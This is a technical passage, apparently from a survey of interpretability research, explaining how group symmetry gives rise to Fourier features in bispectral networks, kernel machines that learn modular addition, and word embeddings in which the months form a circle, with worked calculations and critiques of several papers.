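Sanborn and colleagues replaced the Fourier modes in this formula with lists of complex weights, W_i, that the network had to learn. Each output is the product of W_i x, W_j x and the conjugate of (W_i ⊙ W_j)x, where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. This design uses the fact that the product of two characters is also a character. The only labels used in training marked which signals were transformed copies of one another. The loss penalised both differences between the outputs for such copies and errors in reconstructing the signal from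 W.

The weights of a network trained on 100 natural image patches, each 16 by 16 pixels, and all 256 cyclic translations of each patch converged to the two-dimensional Fourier modes. The weights of a second network, trained on rotated patches, resembled disk harmonics, the corresponding waves on a disk. Both networks were also invariant, to translation and rotation respectively, on images of handwritten digits, which were absent from their training data.

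Sanborn and colleagues suspected that the uniqueness of the bispectrum guaranteed this result. Marchetti and colleagues later proved that such networks have unitary symmetries, but only for the outputs with i = j and for simpler or more complicated versions of them. The simplest version, which they call a power-spectral network, has outputs |W_i x|².

One can also recover the group's multiplication table from a trained network's Fourier weights. The weights form a matrix with one row per neuron and one column per group element. If the rows are the group's characters, multiplying the columns for x and y entry by entry gives the column for x + y, as the columns for 1, 2 and 3 in the p = 5 table of modes show. Multiplying each pair of columns and finding the column closest to the product therefore recovers the multiplication table. With exact Fourier weights, the product's distance is 0 to the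 right column and √(2|G|) to every other column, where |G| is the number of group elements.

Sanborn and colleagues used a version of this procedure that multiplies rows, which for a finite commutative group gives the same table up to relabelling. They trained networks on 100 random signals and all their transformed copies for each of the three commutative groups with eight elements, and recovered the correct table every time.

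Marchetti and colleagues repeated the test with power-spectral networks on the cyclic group C6, the product C2 × C2 × C2, and D3, the group of six symmetries of an equilateral triangle, in which the order of operations matters. They trained the networks by contrastive learning, penalising differences between the outputs for random signals and their transformed copies. The loss also contained a term that pushes the weights towards orthogonality. The recovered tables were correct for all three groups.

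They then added random noise to the transformed copies and trained 20 networks at each noise level. Most runs produced the correct table up to a noise standard deviation of about 0.5, compared with 1 for each coordinate of the clean signals. The success rate fell quickly beyond a critical noise level.

These experiments show that gradient-based training can find the weights the theorem describes. They are weaker evidence about how Fourier features arise in other networks, because the losses directly penalize departures from the theorem's assumptions. The loss of Marchetti and colleagues compares each neuron's outputs separately, which is essential. If it compared only the total Σ_i |W_i x|², any layer with p orthogonal weight lists of norm √p would give p·Σ_g |x(g)|², which is invariant whichever lists are chosen. Each neuron's matrices were also sized to match the group's irreducible representations.

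### How much deviation the theorem allows

A trained network is only approximately invariant. Theorem 17 gives conditions under which the multiplication table can still be recovered. It relies on the unitarity defect, which measures how far two weight lists of equal norm can be from differing by a factor of modulus 1 when their outputs differ by at most a given amount. Let L be the largest absolute entry of W†W − |G|I, so that L = 0 for exactly orthogonal weights. If L is at most |G|/2, the weights for the identity element equal 1 (or the identity matrix), and the defect caused by every group element stays below

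√(1/2 − L/|G|) / (√(|G| + L) + 1),

then the procedure recovers the right table.

Marchetti and colleagues don't evaluate this bound for particular groups. With L = 0, it is 0.205 for a group of six elements and 0.061 for Z_113, which is 8.4% and 0.57% of √|G|, the norm of a weight list. Their Proposition 18 uses the bound to limit how much the output can change under a group element. For σ(z) = |z|² and signals of norm 1, that limit is about 0.042 for the group of six and 0.0037 for Z_113, while the outputs themselves go up to 6 and 113.

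The bound also implies, though the theorem doesn't state it, that most of a weight list's power lies in one mode if a shift by one place changes the list by less than 0.061, apart from a factor of modulus 1. The shift multiplies different modes by different factors, so no single factor could closely match its effect on a list with substantial power in two modes. At p = 113, at most 4.3% of the power can lie outside the strongest mode. A network that met the bound would therefore have clear Fourier features, but the bound is very strict for groups of the size used in modular addition. It is only a sufficient condition, so a network that violates it might still have Fourier features.

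### One-hot inputs carry too little information

The theorem assumes invariance on every signal. In modular addition, the input a is always a one-hot vector, so a neuron receives only p different signals from it. Marchetti and colleagues don't work out this case, but a short calculation shows that the theorem's conclusion fails in it.

For the one-hot vector e_a, the sum Wx equals W(a), so a neuron with σ(z) = |z|² outputs |W(a)|². This output is the same for all one-hot inputs if the weights have equal modulus, whatever their phases. For p = 5, the weights (1, 1, −1, 1, 1) give the output 1 on each of the five inputs. Their squared Fourier coefficients are 9, 4, 4, 4 and 4, so the power is spread over every frequency.

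The difference appears on signals with two nonzero entries. On (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), this neuron outputs |1 + 1|² = 4, but on the shifted copy (0, 1, 1, 0, 0) it outputs |1 − 1|² = 0. Because the neuron adds the two weights before taking the modulus, its output depends on their relative phase, which a one-hot input never reveals. The proofs of Propositions 14 and 15 likewise rely on a neighbourhood of small signals around zero, none of which occurs in the addition table.

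### Real weights need more than one neuron

Marchetti and colleagues name complex weights as a limitation of their theory, since most networks have real weights. Another calculation, not from their paper, shows that the difference is more than notational.

Take a squaring neuron with real weights W and suppose its output (Wx)² is invariant on all real signals. Then SW and W give the same squares everywhere, which is possible only if SW = W or SW = −W. In the second case, applying the shift p times would give W = (−1)^p W = −W, since p is odd, so W would be zero. Hence SW = W, and all the weights are equal. A single real squaring neuron with a sinusoid for weights is never invariant. (For even p there is one exception, the alternating list 1, −1, 1, −1, ….)

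Two real neurons together can do what one complex neuron does. With θ = 2πk/p, the sum

(Σ_g cos(θg) x(g))² + (Σ_g sin(θg) x(g))²

equals |x̂(k)|² and is therefore invariant. On the one-hot signal at 0, for p = 5 and k = 1, the cosine neuron outputs 1 and the sine neuron 0. On the one-hot signal at 1, they output 0.095 and 0.905. The total is 1 in both cases.

The cosine and sine neurons must have equal coefficients in the sum, which conflicts with Proposition 15. If orthogonal real squaring neurons have coefficients that all differ, invariance forces every weight list to be constant. Coefficients are almost never equal in a random complex network, but they must be equal in pairs in a real invariant one. The calculation can be repaired if the coefficients are equal in pairs and in no larger groups. Each pair of neurons then spans the plane of cosines and sines of one frequency, and both weight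 lists are pure waves. If four neurons share a coefficient, their lists can mix two frequencies.

ReLU neurons can be invariant without any waves. Give a network p neurons whose weight lists are the p shifted copies of an arbitrary list g, and add up their outputs:

Σ_s ReLU(Σ_x g(x − s) · input(x)).

Shifting the input only changes which neuron produces which term, so the total is invariant for every signal and every g. This is a convolutional layer followed by a sum, as in many image networks. *A Classification of G-invariant Shallow Neural Networks* (2022) describes such networks in general. Every invariant network in its class is a sum of irreducible ones, each associated with a way for the group to permute coordinates and possibly change their signs. "Irreducible" here means that the group can move any coordinate to any other, up to sign. This differs from its meaning in Fourier analysis,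 since the underlying space can still split into Fourier modes. For Z_p with odd prime p, an irreducible action either leaves one coordinate fixed or cycles through p of them.

In real-valued networks, the total output can be invariant because of a relation between neurons, which need not restrict the weights within each neuron. The complex theorem excludes the convolutional solution because that solution's neurons have equal coefficients and weight lists that are generally not orthogonal.

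### The invariance that addition does have

Modular addition also has a different symmetry from the one in the theorem, since a network that computes the sum can't be invariant to a shift of a alone. Among the moves that shift a and b, only

(a, b) → (a + s, b − s)

leaves the sum unchanged for every s.

Marchetti and colleagues extend their theorem to signals that live on several copies of the group, and this extension can accommodate the move. The two inputs together have 2p positions. The move shifts the first p in one direction and the other p in the opposite direction, so they form two copies of Z_p. Suppose a complex neuron with weights u and v outputs |ux + vy|² and is invariant to this move on all pairs of signals x and y. The argument for one copy then shows that the move multiplies both weight lists by the same factor of modulus 1. If neither list is zero, this gives

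u(a) = A χ_k(a) and v(b) = B χ_(−k)(b)

for constants A and B. On one-hot inputs the output is

|A|² + |B|² + 2|A||B| cos(θ(a + b) + φ),

where φ is the phase of A minus that of B. This is a cosine of the sum, and apart from a constant it is what a network needs in order to add.

With real weights, the same result again requires two squaring neurons. The first has weights cos(θa) and cos(θb), and the second has weights sin(θa) and −sin(θb). Their outputs add up to 2 + 2cos(θ(a + b)). For p = 5 and k = 1, every pair with sum 2 gives 2 + 2cos(4π/5) ≈ 0.38.

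| Pair (a, b) | First neuron | Second neuron | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 0.0365 | 0.3455 | 0.3820 |
| (1, 1) | 0.3820 | 0.0000 | 0.3820 |
| (2, 0) | 0.0365 | 0.3455 | 0.3820 |
| (3, 4) | 0.2500 | 0.1320 | 0.3820 |
| (4, 3) | 0.2500 | 0.1320 | 0.3820 |

Neither neuron is invariant on its own, although both have pure Fourier weights. The phases of each neuron satisfy α + β = 0, so phase alignment gives both neurons the same output phase. Their unwanted cos(θ(a − b)) terms have opposite signs and cancel. This is the smallest case of the cancellation across neurons that Gromov measured in trained networks.

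The theorem therefore comes close to explaining the features, but it needs an assumption that the task doesn't provide. Fourier weights would follow if each complex neuron, or each pair of real squaring neurons with equal output weights, had to be invariant on all signals. Modular addition requires only that the network as a whole choose the right answer on p² particular inputs. The theorem is even further from explaining trained transformers because, according to Marchetti and colleagues, it is unclear whether attention has unitary symmetries.

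They also point out that many networks, as well as parts of the brain, develop localised waves such as wavelets. A theorem that permits only characters can't explain these waves, so they suggest a more general algebraic structure, the groupoid, in which composition is defined only locally.

### Equivariant maps between Fourier features

Equivariance describes the remaining shifts better, since the output should move when the input does. Hwang, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Prime Fourier Embeddings*, prove a theorem about linear maps with this property. They start from inputs that are already waves. For each prime q in a chosen set and each depth d, they encode a whole number a as the pair

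(cos(2πa/q^(d+1)), sin(2πa/q^(d+1))).

Adding 1 to *a* rotates the pair for prime q and depth d by an angle of 2π/q^(d+1). The 16 primes from 3 to 59 and six depths give 96 pairs, so each number becomes a list of 192 entries.

Their theorem concerns linear maps from this list to another of the same kind that commute with the rotations. Such a map can't mix pairs with different periods, so its matrix consists of separate 2 × 2 blocks. Within each block, it must commute with a rotation by an angle that is not a multiple of 180 degrees, and only scaled rotations do that,

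λ · [[cos φ, −sin φ], [sin φ, cos φ]], with λ ≥ 0.

The proof treats each pair as two conjugate complex characters and applies Schur's lemma, by which every equivariant map between different characters is zero. Real circulant matrices have the same form, with one block for each nonzero frequency of Z_p.

Hwang and colleagues tested whether trained networks keep the primes separate. In their network, each prime has its own wave features, which stay fixed during training. A small nonlinear encoder, shared by all primes, processes each prime's features, and a two-layer classifier combines the results. After training the network on addition modulo one prime, they set the features of one prime at a time to zero and measured how much accuracy fell.

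With at least ten primes in the encoding, removing the features of the task's own prime lowered accuracy by 0.82 to 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1, while removing another prime's features lowered it by 0.03 to 0.09. With eight primes or fewer, removing another prime's features had an effect statistically indistinguishable from zero in most configurations. For moduli that are products of different primes, such as 15 = 3 × 5 or 385 = 5 × 7 × 11, removing a prime factor's features lowered accuracy by 0.29 to 0.88, and removing any other prime's features had no detectable effect in 77% of configurations. The experiments covered 85 configurations but used a single random seed.

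As a control, Hwang and colleagues kept the same waves but scrambled which prime's features went to which encoder input. Removing the row assigned to the task's prime then reduced accuracy by 0.10 to 0.55, and removing other rows reduced it by 0.14 to 0.46. They conclude that the clean separation in the main experiment comes from the equivariant block structure.

The results have a simpler explanation. A number's remainder modulo 7 barely helps to find its remainder modulo 5 when the numbers come from a wide range, so a network that has learned addition modulo 5 has little use for the features of 7. Scrambling spreads the useful features over several rows, so removing any of those rows does damage. The architecture also processes the rows separately before the classifier combines them. The experiments show that the network uses the informative features, but they don't test whether its learned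 maps commute with the rotations. The theorem applies only to linear maps, and the trained network contains ReLUs.

Hwang and colleagues don't explain why gradient descent would reach an equivariant solution. They note that the loss stays the same under simultaneous rotations, but that this doesn't guarantee that gradient descent preserves the symmetry. The theorem of Marchetti and colleagues doesn't explain it either, because it assumes the network is already invariant. An explanation requires theorems about how the weights change during training.

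## Circulant data statistics in kernel machines and word embeddings

Some learning methods compute a matrix from the data and take their features from it. If the data are symmetric under shifts, that matrix can be circulant, in which case its eigenvectors are the Fourier modes. This makes the symmetry explanation easier to check than in a neural network, where it has to account for how each neuron's weights change during training. Two examples are a kernel machine that learns modular addition and word embeddings in which the months of the year form a circle.

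### A kernel machine that learns features

A kernel machine uses a function k, the kernel, to measure the similarity between a new input x and each training input x_i, and outputs the weighted sum Σ_i α_i k(x, x_i). Training solves a system of linear equations for the coefficients α_i that make the output match every training label exactly. Ordinary kernel machines don't learn features, because k doesn't depend on the labels.

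Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, study a method that does adjust its kernel, the recursive feature machine. For modular addition, its input x is the one-hot vector of a followed by the one-hot vector of b, which makes 2p entries. The kernel contains a 2p × 2p feature matrix M, for instance in the quadratic form k(x, x′) = (xᵀMx′)². M starts as the identity matrix, and each iteration has three steps:

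1. Solve the linear equations for the coefficients α_i. This gives a predictor f that fits all the training pairs.
2. At each training input x, compute how strongly each of the p outputs of f responds to each of the 2p input entries. These derivatives form a 2p × p matrix D(x). Average D(x)D(x)ᵀ over the training inputs to get the average gradient outer product, which is large in the input directions that affect the output most.
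3. Replace M with the square root of that matrix and return to the first step.

The gradients here describe how the output depends on the input. The method never follows a gradient to adjust α_i or M.

The first iteration is bound to fail on new pairs. When M is the identity, xᵀx′ counts the numbers that two pairs have in common, so a held-out pair (a, b) resembles only the training pairs that share its a or its b. Its score for each answer is a term for a plus a term for b, as in a linear model. These scores favour answers that occurred with a or b in training, and the correct answer never occurred with either.

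In Mallinar and colleagues' experiments with p = 61, accuracy on held-out pairs stayed near zero for about eight iterations and then rose sharply to 100%. The same happened with a Gaussian kernel, and for subtraction, multiplication and division. The training loss was zero at every iteration, so it could not be used to predict the rise, and the held-out loss was also flat at the start.

The feature matrix, however, changed from the beginning. By the end it had the form

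M = [[A, Cᵀ], [C, A]], with A = c₁I + c₂J,

where J is the matrix of all ones and C is circulant. (Mallinar and colleagues also use "circulant" for matrices that are constant along the wrapped anti-diagonals, which are circulant matrices with their rows in reverse order.) They track the change with a measure called circulant deviation. For each wrapped diagonal of C, it adds up the squared differences between the entries and their mean, and it divides the total over all diagonals by the sum of all squared entries. A circulant matrix scores 0, and a 61 × 61 matrix of independent random numbers with mean zero scores about 0.98. Circulant deviation fell almost linearly over the first ten iterations, most of which brought no improvement on held-out pairs.

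### What the symmetry of the table implies for M

The symmetry of the addition table explains the form of A but doesn't explain C. The following argument is not in the paper. If the machine is trained on the full table, the average gradient outer product sums the contributions of all outputs and all pairs, so it stays the same under each of the p² moves that preserve the table, and so does every M computed from it.

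The rows of C belong to one input and its columns to the other, so the moves shift them independently. Only a constant matrix is unchanged by all such shifts. In A, rows and columns shift together, which alone would allow any circulant matrix. But the table is also unchanged when a, b and c are all multiplied by the same nonzero number. For prime p, this multiplication can turn any nonzero difference between two numbers into any other, so the off-diagonal entries of A must all be equal. This gives A = c₁I + c₂J, as in the experiments.

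On the full table, then, C would be constant. Mallinar and colleagues trained on random subsets of the table, so the stripes they found must come from the missing pairs. A random subset has no exact shift symmetry, yet the iteration produced a matrix that is unchanged by p of the p² moves. The task's symmetry makes such a matrix a natural candidate but doesn't explain why the iteration amplifies one.

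### Random circulant features

If the machine relies on circulant structure, supplying that structure in advance should make the task easy. Mallinar and colleagues drew the entries of C's first column uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and shifted that column to fill in the others. They set A to I − J/p, transformed the one-hot inputs with the fourth root of the resulting M, and trained an ordinary Gaussian kernel machine on them once. It did better than the recursive feature machine, which had to learn its features.

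Transforming the inputs also helped neural networks with one hidden layer of squaring neurons. When trained on 17.5% of the pairs, these networks reached 100% accuracy on held-out pairs within several hundred epochs with transformed inputs, but had not reached it after 3,000 epochs with one-hot inputs. Mallinar and colleagues conclude that the task requires no structure beyond a generic circulant matrix.

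Part of the reason can be seen in the quadratic kernel. Let h be the first column of C. The off-diagonal blocks contribute

h(b′ − a) + h(b − a′)

to the similarity of the pairs (a, b) and (a′, b′). The two positions coincide exactly when a + b = a′ + b′. If the entries of h are uniform between 0 and 1, the square of this sum averages 4/3 when the positions coincide and 7/6 when they differ. Pairs with the same sum are therefore more alike on average, although h itself is random. This can't be the full explanation, because Mallinar and colleagues report that random anti-diagonal matrices work about as well. For those, the positions coincide when the two pairs have the same difference.

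A circulant matrix has Fourier modes as eigenvectors, but it can give weight to all of them. The random matrix C in these experiments has power at every frequency. The learned feature matrices are not low-rank either, although a rank-4 solution exists that uses the cosine and sine of one frequency for each of the two inputs. The recursive feature machine thus learns addition without narrowing its features to a few frequencies, whereas the transformer of Nanda and colleagues did narrow them.

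### The same matrices in neural networks

Mallinar and colleagues also trained networks with quadratic activations and 1,024 hidden neurons on half of the table. If W is the matrix of input weights, WᵀW is a 2p × 2p matrix that plays the role of M. WᵀW was also block-circulant, and its correlation with the square root of the network's average gradient outer product was 0.955 for addition and at least 0.92 for the other three operations.

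A block-circulant WᵀW is a property of all the neurons together, and it doesn't imply that any single neuron's weights form a wave. For example, a convolutional layer also has a circulant WᵀW, but its weight lists are the shifted copies of one arbitrary list. So the single frequency in each trained neuron needs a further explanation.

Mallinar and colleagues argue that no general account of grokking can rest on weight norms or a particular optimiser, because their kernel machine has neither. That is right for an account meant to cover both kernel machines and networks, but weight norms could still matter in networks, and one of their own experiments suggests that they can. With plain stochastic gradient descent on 40% of the pairs, a squaring network failed to generalise without regularisation. It succeeded with either weight decay or a penalty on the trace of the average gradient outer product,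 although Gromov's networks had needed neither.

### Multiplication and the discrete logarithm

For multiplication modulo 61, the feature matrix shows a visible pattern only after the rows and columns of each block are reordered. Modulo a prime p, every nonzero number is a power of a single number, called a generator. For example, 2 is a generator modulo 5, since its powers for the exponents 0 to 3 are 1, 2, 4 and 3. Multiplying two numbers adds their exponents, so 2 · 4 = 2¹ · 2² = 2³ = 3 modulo 5. The exponent of a number is called its discrete logarithm. Since exponents add modulo p − 1, the nonzero numbers form a cyclic group with p − 1 elements under multiplication.

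When Mallinar and colleagues sorted the rows and columns by discrete logarithm to base 2, the off-diagonal blocks showed the same stripes as for addition. They also prove that if reordering by one generator makes a matrix circulant, reordering by any other does too. The stripes are good evidence that the cyclic order comes from the operation, because nothing in the one-hot inputs or the usual numbering of the rows would lead a learner to put 4 between 2 and 3.

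### What the kernel machine computes

One theorem in the paper connects circulant features to the Fourier method of addition. Mallinar and colleagues state it for subtraction, and the version for addition differs only in the order of some rows. For each possible answer ℓ, the p × p table T that marks the pairs with a − b = ℓ is a power of the shift matrix. They train a separate quadratic kernel machine for each answer on all p² pairs, with the ℓ-th power of a shift matrix in the off-diagonal blocks of its matrix M. The machine's output is then x₁ᵀTx₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the two halves of the input.

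Since T is circulant, one can compute the same output by taking the Fourier transforms of x₁ and x₂, combining them frequency by frequency and transforming back. This holds for all real inputs, not just one-hot ones. But M already contains the table the machine is supposed to learn. The theorem describes what a kernel machine does with ideal features but doesn't explain how the iteration finds them. The actual method also differs in using one M for all answers. Mallinar and colleagues only conjecture that an implicit Fourier representation explains its success with more general circulant matrices and incomplete data.

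### The circle of months

In text, the statistics of pairs of words are informative, so there the argument from symmetry to features is more direct. A word embedding assigns each word a list of numbers, which a model such as word2vec learns from how often words occur near each other. Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j occur together and P_i the overall frequency of word i. Karkada and colleagues start from the matrix

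M*_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j)),

which is positive when two words occur together more often than they would by chance. They rely on an earlier result that the learned embeddings are approximately the leading eigenvectors of M*, each multiplied by the square root of the absolute value of its eigenvalue. Word2vec does train by gradient descent, but this result predicts where the training ends.

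Number the months 0 to 11 and suppose that M* depends only on the distance d between two months around the year, M*_ij = C(d). The 12 × 12 matrix is then circulant and symmetric. Its eigenvalues are

λ_k = Σ_d C(d) cos(2πkd/12), for d = 0, 1, …, 11.

For k from 1 to 5, each λ_k belongs to a cosine and a sine. If λ_k is positive, these two eigenvectors give month m the coordinates

√(λ_k/6) · (cos(2πkm/12), sin(2πkm/12)).

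For k = 1, the twelve months lie on a circle in calendar order, 30 degrees apart. For k = 2, they go around a second circle twice. Adding one coordinate from k = 2 as a third dimension bends the first circle into a saddle shape.

Symmetry produces the circles, but their sizes depend on C. In Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues find that C falls off roughly exponentially with distance. Suppose, for illustration, that it halves with every month, with all the ways around the year added up, so that C(d) = Σ_n (1/2)^|d + 12n|. The eigenvalues are then

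λ_k = 0.75 / (1.25 − cos(2πk/12)),

or 1.95, 1.00, 0.60, 0.43, 0.35 and 0.33 for k = 1 to 6. The slowest wave has the largest eigenvalue, so a two-dimensional picture of the embeddings shows the simple circle.

Karkada and colleagues trained embeddings on 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia and found the predicted circle, which also appeared in the internal activations of the language model Gemma 2 2B. The fit is imperfect. M* has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, so the embeddings reflect the eigenvalues' absolute values, and the theory predicts the relative sizes of the waves better than their absolute sizes.

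They also tested years, which don't wrap around. The co-occurrence matrix for years is constant along ordinary diagonals instead of wrapped ones, so it is not circulant. The embeddings still oscillate, but their frequencies are not whole numbers. The curves have kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them that co-occurrence no longer depends only on the interval between two years.

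Karkada and colleagues set all the entries of M* between two months to zero, as if months occurred together only by chance, and computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for the full vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order. They attribute this to the many other words that are seasonal, such as "ski", which occurs more often near "December" than near "August". If N words share a dependence on the time of year, the corresponding eigenvalues grow in proportion to N, while the deleted block always has 144 entries, so deleting it hardly changes the leading eigenvectors. Ten seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the words "one" to "seventeen" were not. The circle therefore comes from the shift symmetry of a much larger set of words than the months.

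### The theorem for other groups

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend this result from cyclic groups to all finite groups. They assume that the words correspond one-to-one to the n elements of a group G and that M* doesn't change when the same group element acts on both words. Then M*(g, h) = C(g⁻¹h) for some function C. For an irreducible representation ρ with d × d unitary matrices, define

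Ĉ(ρ) = Σ_g C(g)ρ(g).

This matrix equals its own conjugate transpose because M* is symmetric, so it has real eigenvalues. If u is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, every entry of ρ(g)u, as a function of g, is an eigenvector of M* with the same λ. The proof takes one line. Substituting h = gk gives

Σ_h C(g⁻¹h)ρ(h)u = ρ(g) Σ_k C(k)ρ(k)u = λρ(g)u.

In a suitable basis, the embedding of the word g therefore consists of the numbers √(λd/n) · ρ(g)_as with λ > 0, in decreasing order of λ. For the cyclic group, d = 1 and Ĉ(ρ) is an ordinary Fourier coefficient. C determines which of the functions available from the group are large enough to appear in an embedding of limited dimension.

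For the months, Storan and colleagues used a Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. To separate the month of May from the verb, they kept 3,129 of the 19,115 occurrences of "may". Replacing each entry of M* with the average of all entries at the same distance accounts for 87% of the variance. The largest eigenvalues are 2.17 and 1.59 for k = 1, and 0.88 and 0.76 for k = 2. Exact symmetry would make the two values for each k equal. After rotating each predicted plane to fit the data, they obtained a mean cosine similarity of 0.96 between the predicted and actual positions of the months, compared with 0.35 for shuffled labels.

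Music provides a stronger test because the symmetry and the eigenvalues suggest different structures. Storan and colleagues took 24,374 chords from 371 Bach chorales and analysed the 24 major and minor triads. Transposition and inversion (which exchanges major and minor) generate a dihedral group with 24 elements, in which the order of operations matters. Averaging M* over this group preserves 82.2% of its variance, compared with 83.0% for transpositions alone. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close to 82.2%.

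The leading plane for the chords belongs almost entirely to the representation with frequency 5, which turns by 150 degrees per semitone. A fifth is seven semitones, or 1,050 degrees, which is 30 degrees short of three full turns, so chords a fifth apart are neighbours and the plane shows the circle of fifths from music theory. If the slowest wave had come first, chords a semitone apart would have been neighbours. The predicted positions match the data with a mean cosine similarity of 0.98 in this plane, 0.94 in the next and 0.80 in the third. Months and transpositions have the same twelvefold symmetry, but a different frequency comes first in each because their statistics differ.

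The third test uses the night sky, where the group is the continuous group of rotations of a sphere. If the association between two stars depends only on the angle between them, the theory predicts spherical harmonics, the counterparts of Fourier modes on a sphere. Storan and colleagues reanalysed published activations of the language model Mistral Large 2 for 188 stars and constellations. The leading components were mainly harmonics of degree 1, then degree 2, then degree 3. The degree-1 pattern matched the true positions with a mean cosine similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.12 for shuffled objects.

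The corresponding result for text is weaker. In four astronomy books the similarity was 0.55, compared with 0.22 after shuffling, and these books were selected from 24 because co-occurrence in them correlated with position in the sky. The paper's simulations suggest that 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would raise the similarity to the language model's level, but the theorem does not cover that model's activations.

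### Decaying and flat spectra

Months and modular addition both have cyclic symmetry, but their eigenvalues differ. With one number fixed, the addition table is a power of the shift matrix, so all its eigenvalues have modulus 1. The table below compares the months example with addition modulo 12 so that both have the same number of frequencies.

| Frequency k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
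| Months, association halving each month | 1.95 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Addition, one number fixed (modulus) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A method that keeps the directions with the largest eigenvalues will choose frequency 1 for the months. For the addition table, it does not favour any frequency, or a single frequency over a mixture. The block A of the feature matrix likewise has the same eigenvalue, c₁, for every nonzero frequency. For prime p, multiplying all the numbers by a constant can turn any nonzero frequency into any other while leaving the table unchanged. Month statistics lack this symmetry because multiplying the month numbers by 5 would make neighbours of months that are five months apart, and those occur together less often than January and February.

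When eigenvalues differ between frequencies, the waves are also less sensitive to irregularities in the data. In the counts of Storan and colleagues, the two eigenvalues for k = 1 differ by 0.58, so the symmetry is far from exact. Yet both are well above the values for k = 2, and each of the four leading eigenvectors has at least 86% of its power at one frequency. When all frequencies have equal eigenvalues, even a small disturbance, such as a few pairs missing from the training set, can determine which mixture of frequencies comes first.

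## What the symmetry of the task leaves undetermined

A network can share every symmetry of the addition table but still have no waves in its weights. The simplest example is a lookup table with one squaring neuron for each pair (a₀, b₀). The neuron's lists u, v and w are 1 at a₀, b₀ and a₀ + b₀ respectively, and 0 elsewhere.

On the input (a, b), the neuron for that pair outputs (1 + 1)² = 4 and adds it to the correct answer's score. A wrong answer c receives 1 from the neuron for (a, c − a), which matches only the first number, and 1 from the neuron for (c − b, b), which matches only the second. The correct answer therefore scores 4 and every other answer scores 2, for every input pair. This takes 25 neurons for p = 5.

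Shifting a by s and b by t turns the neuron for (a₀, b₀) into the neuron for (a₀ + s, b₀ + t). This only reorders the neurons, so the scores stay the same. Yet each weight list is a single spike, so its power is spread evenly over all frequencies.

*Feature Emergence via Margin Maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) gives a version that can store any table. Each neuron gets a partner with the sign of v reversed, and the two have output weights of 1/4 and −1/4. Since (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy, together they output 1 on their own pair and 0 on every other. The resulting 2p² neurons reproduce a random table as easily as the addition table. Morwani and colleagues add that such solutions have a smaller margin than the Fourier ones, but symmetry alone doesn't require a large margin.

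### Neurons of almost any shape

Spikes are not special either. Take any two lists u and v, and let w be their cyclic convolution, w(z) = Σ_x u(x)v(z − x). Build a network from p² squaring neurons, one for each s and t, with weights u(a − s), v(b − t) and w(c − s − t). A direct calculation, not taken from the paper, gives

score(c) = constant + 2 Σ_z w(z) w(z + c − a − b).

The sum adds up the products of w and a shifted copy of itself. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is largest when the shift is zero, that is, when c = a + b. For prime p, no other shift reaches this maximum unless w is constant. Almost any choice of u and v therefore yields a network that has the full shift symmetry and adds correctly. The lookup table is the special case where they are spikes, and waves of a single frequency are another.

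These networks are wide. At p = 71 they need 5,041 neurons, ten times as many as the 500 in the networks that Morwani and colleagues trained. But a limit on width doesn't force waves either, at least for ReLU neurons. Let n be the ordinary sum a + b, which lies between 0 and 2p − 2. For any whole number m, the combination

ReLU(n − m + 1) − 2 ReLU(n − m) + ReLU(n − m − 1)

equals 1 if n = m and 0 for every other whole number n. Adding the combinations for m = c and m = c + p gives 1 if c is the right answer and 0 if it isn't. All the answers can share the same 2p − 1 neurons, or 141 at p = 71, and the input weights of these neurons are straight ramps. The ramps do reach values of about 2p, so a training procedure that favours small weights would have a reason to avoid them.

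### Symmetry across random seeds

Symmetry does constrain training, but the constraint applies to the whole collection of networks that different random seeds produce. Let θ stand for all the weights of a network, and let g be one of the moves that preserve the table. Write gθ for the relabelled network, in which u(a) has moved to position a + s, v(b) to b + t and w(c) to c + s + t. On the full table, θ and gθ have the same loss L, because gθ treats each shifted pair exactly as θ treats the original pair. Since g only reorders the weights, the gradients match too, ∇L(gθ) = g∇L(θ). A step of gradient descent with step size η then satisfies

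gθ − η∇L(gθ) = g(θ − η∇L(θ)).

So a run that starts from the relabelled weights ends at the relabelled version of the original result. If the initial weights are drawn independently from one distribution, θ and gθ are equally likely starting points, so each trained network is exactly as likely as any of its shifted copies. It is also enough for the initial weights to be exchangeable, a weaker condition which means that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution.

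*Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a broader result for modular addition, covering arbitrary relabellings with separate permutations for a, b and c. For a network of squaring neurons with independent, identically distributed initial weights, gradient training on a relabelled table produces each relabelled network with the same probability as training on the original table produces the original network. The addition table is therefore exactly as hard to learn as any relabelled version of it.

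Treating all relabellings alike increases the data a learner needs, whereas one that knew the rule in advance would need essentially none. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that a kernel method that treats relabellings this way, and chooses its kernel before seeing the data, must train on a constant fraction of the p² pairs. With fewer, its expected squared error is at least half that of a predictor that always outputs zero, though they leave open whether its highest-scoring answer could still be right. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) derives a lower bound on the data needed by any learner, kernel or not, that treats the labels alike.

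The choice of optimiser matters little here. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022) proves that gradient descent and its stochastic version treat the input coordinates alike in fully connected networks. Mohamadi and colleagues extend their own result to Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Shifts only reorder the weights, so Adam's updates are reordered in the same way.

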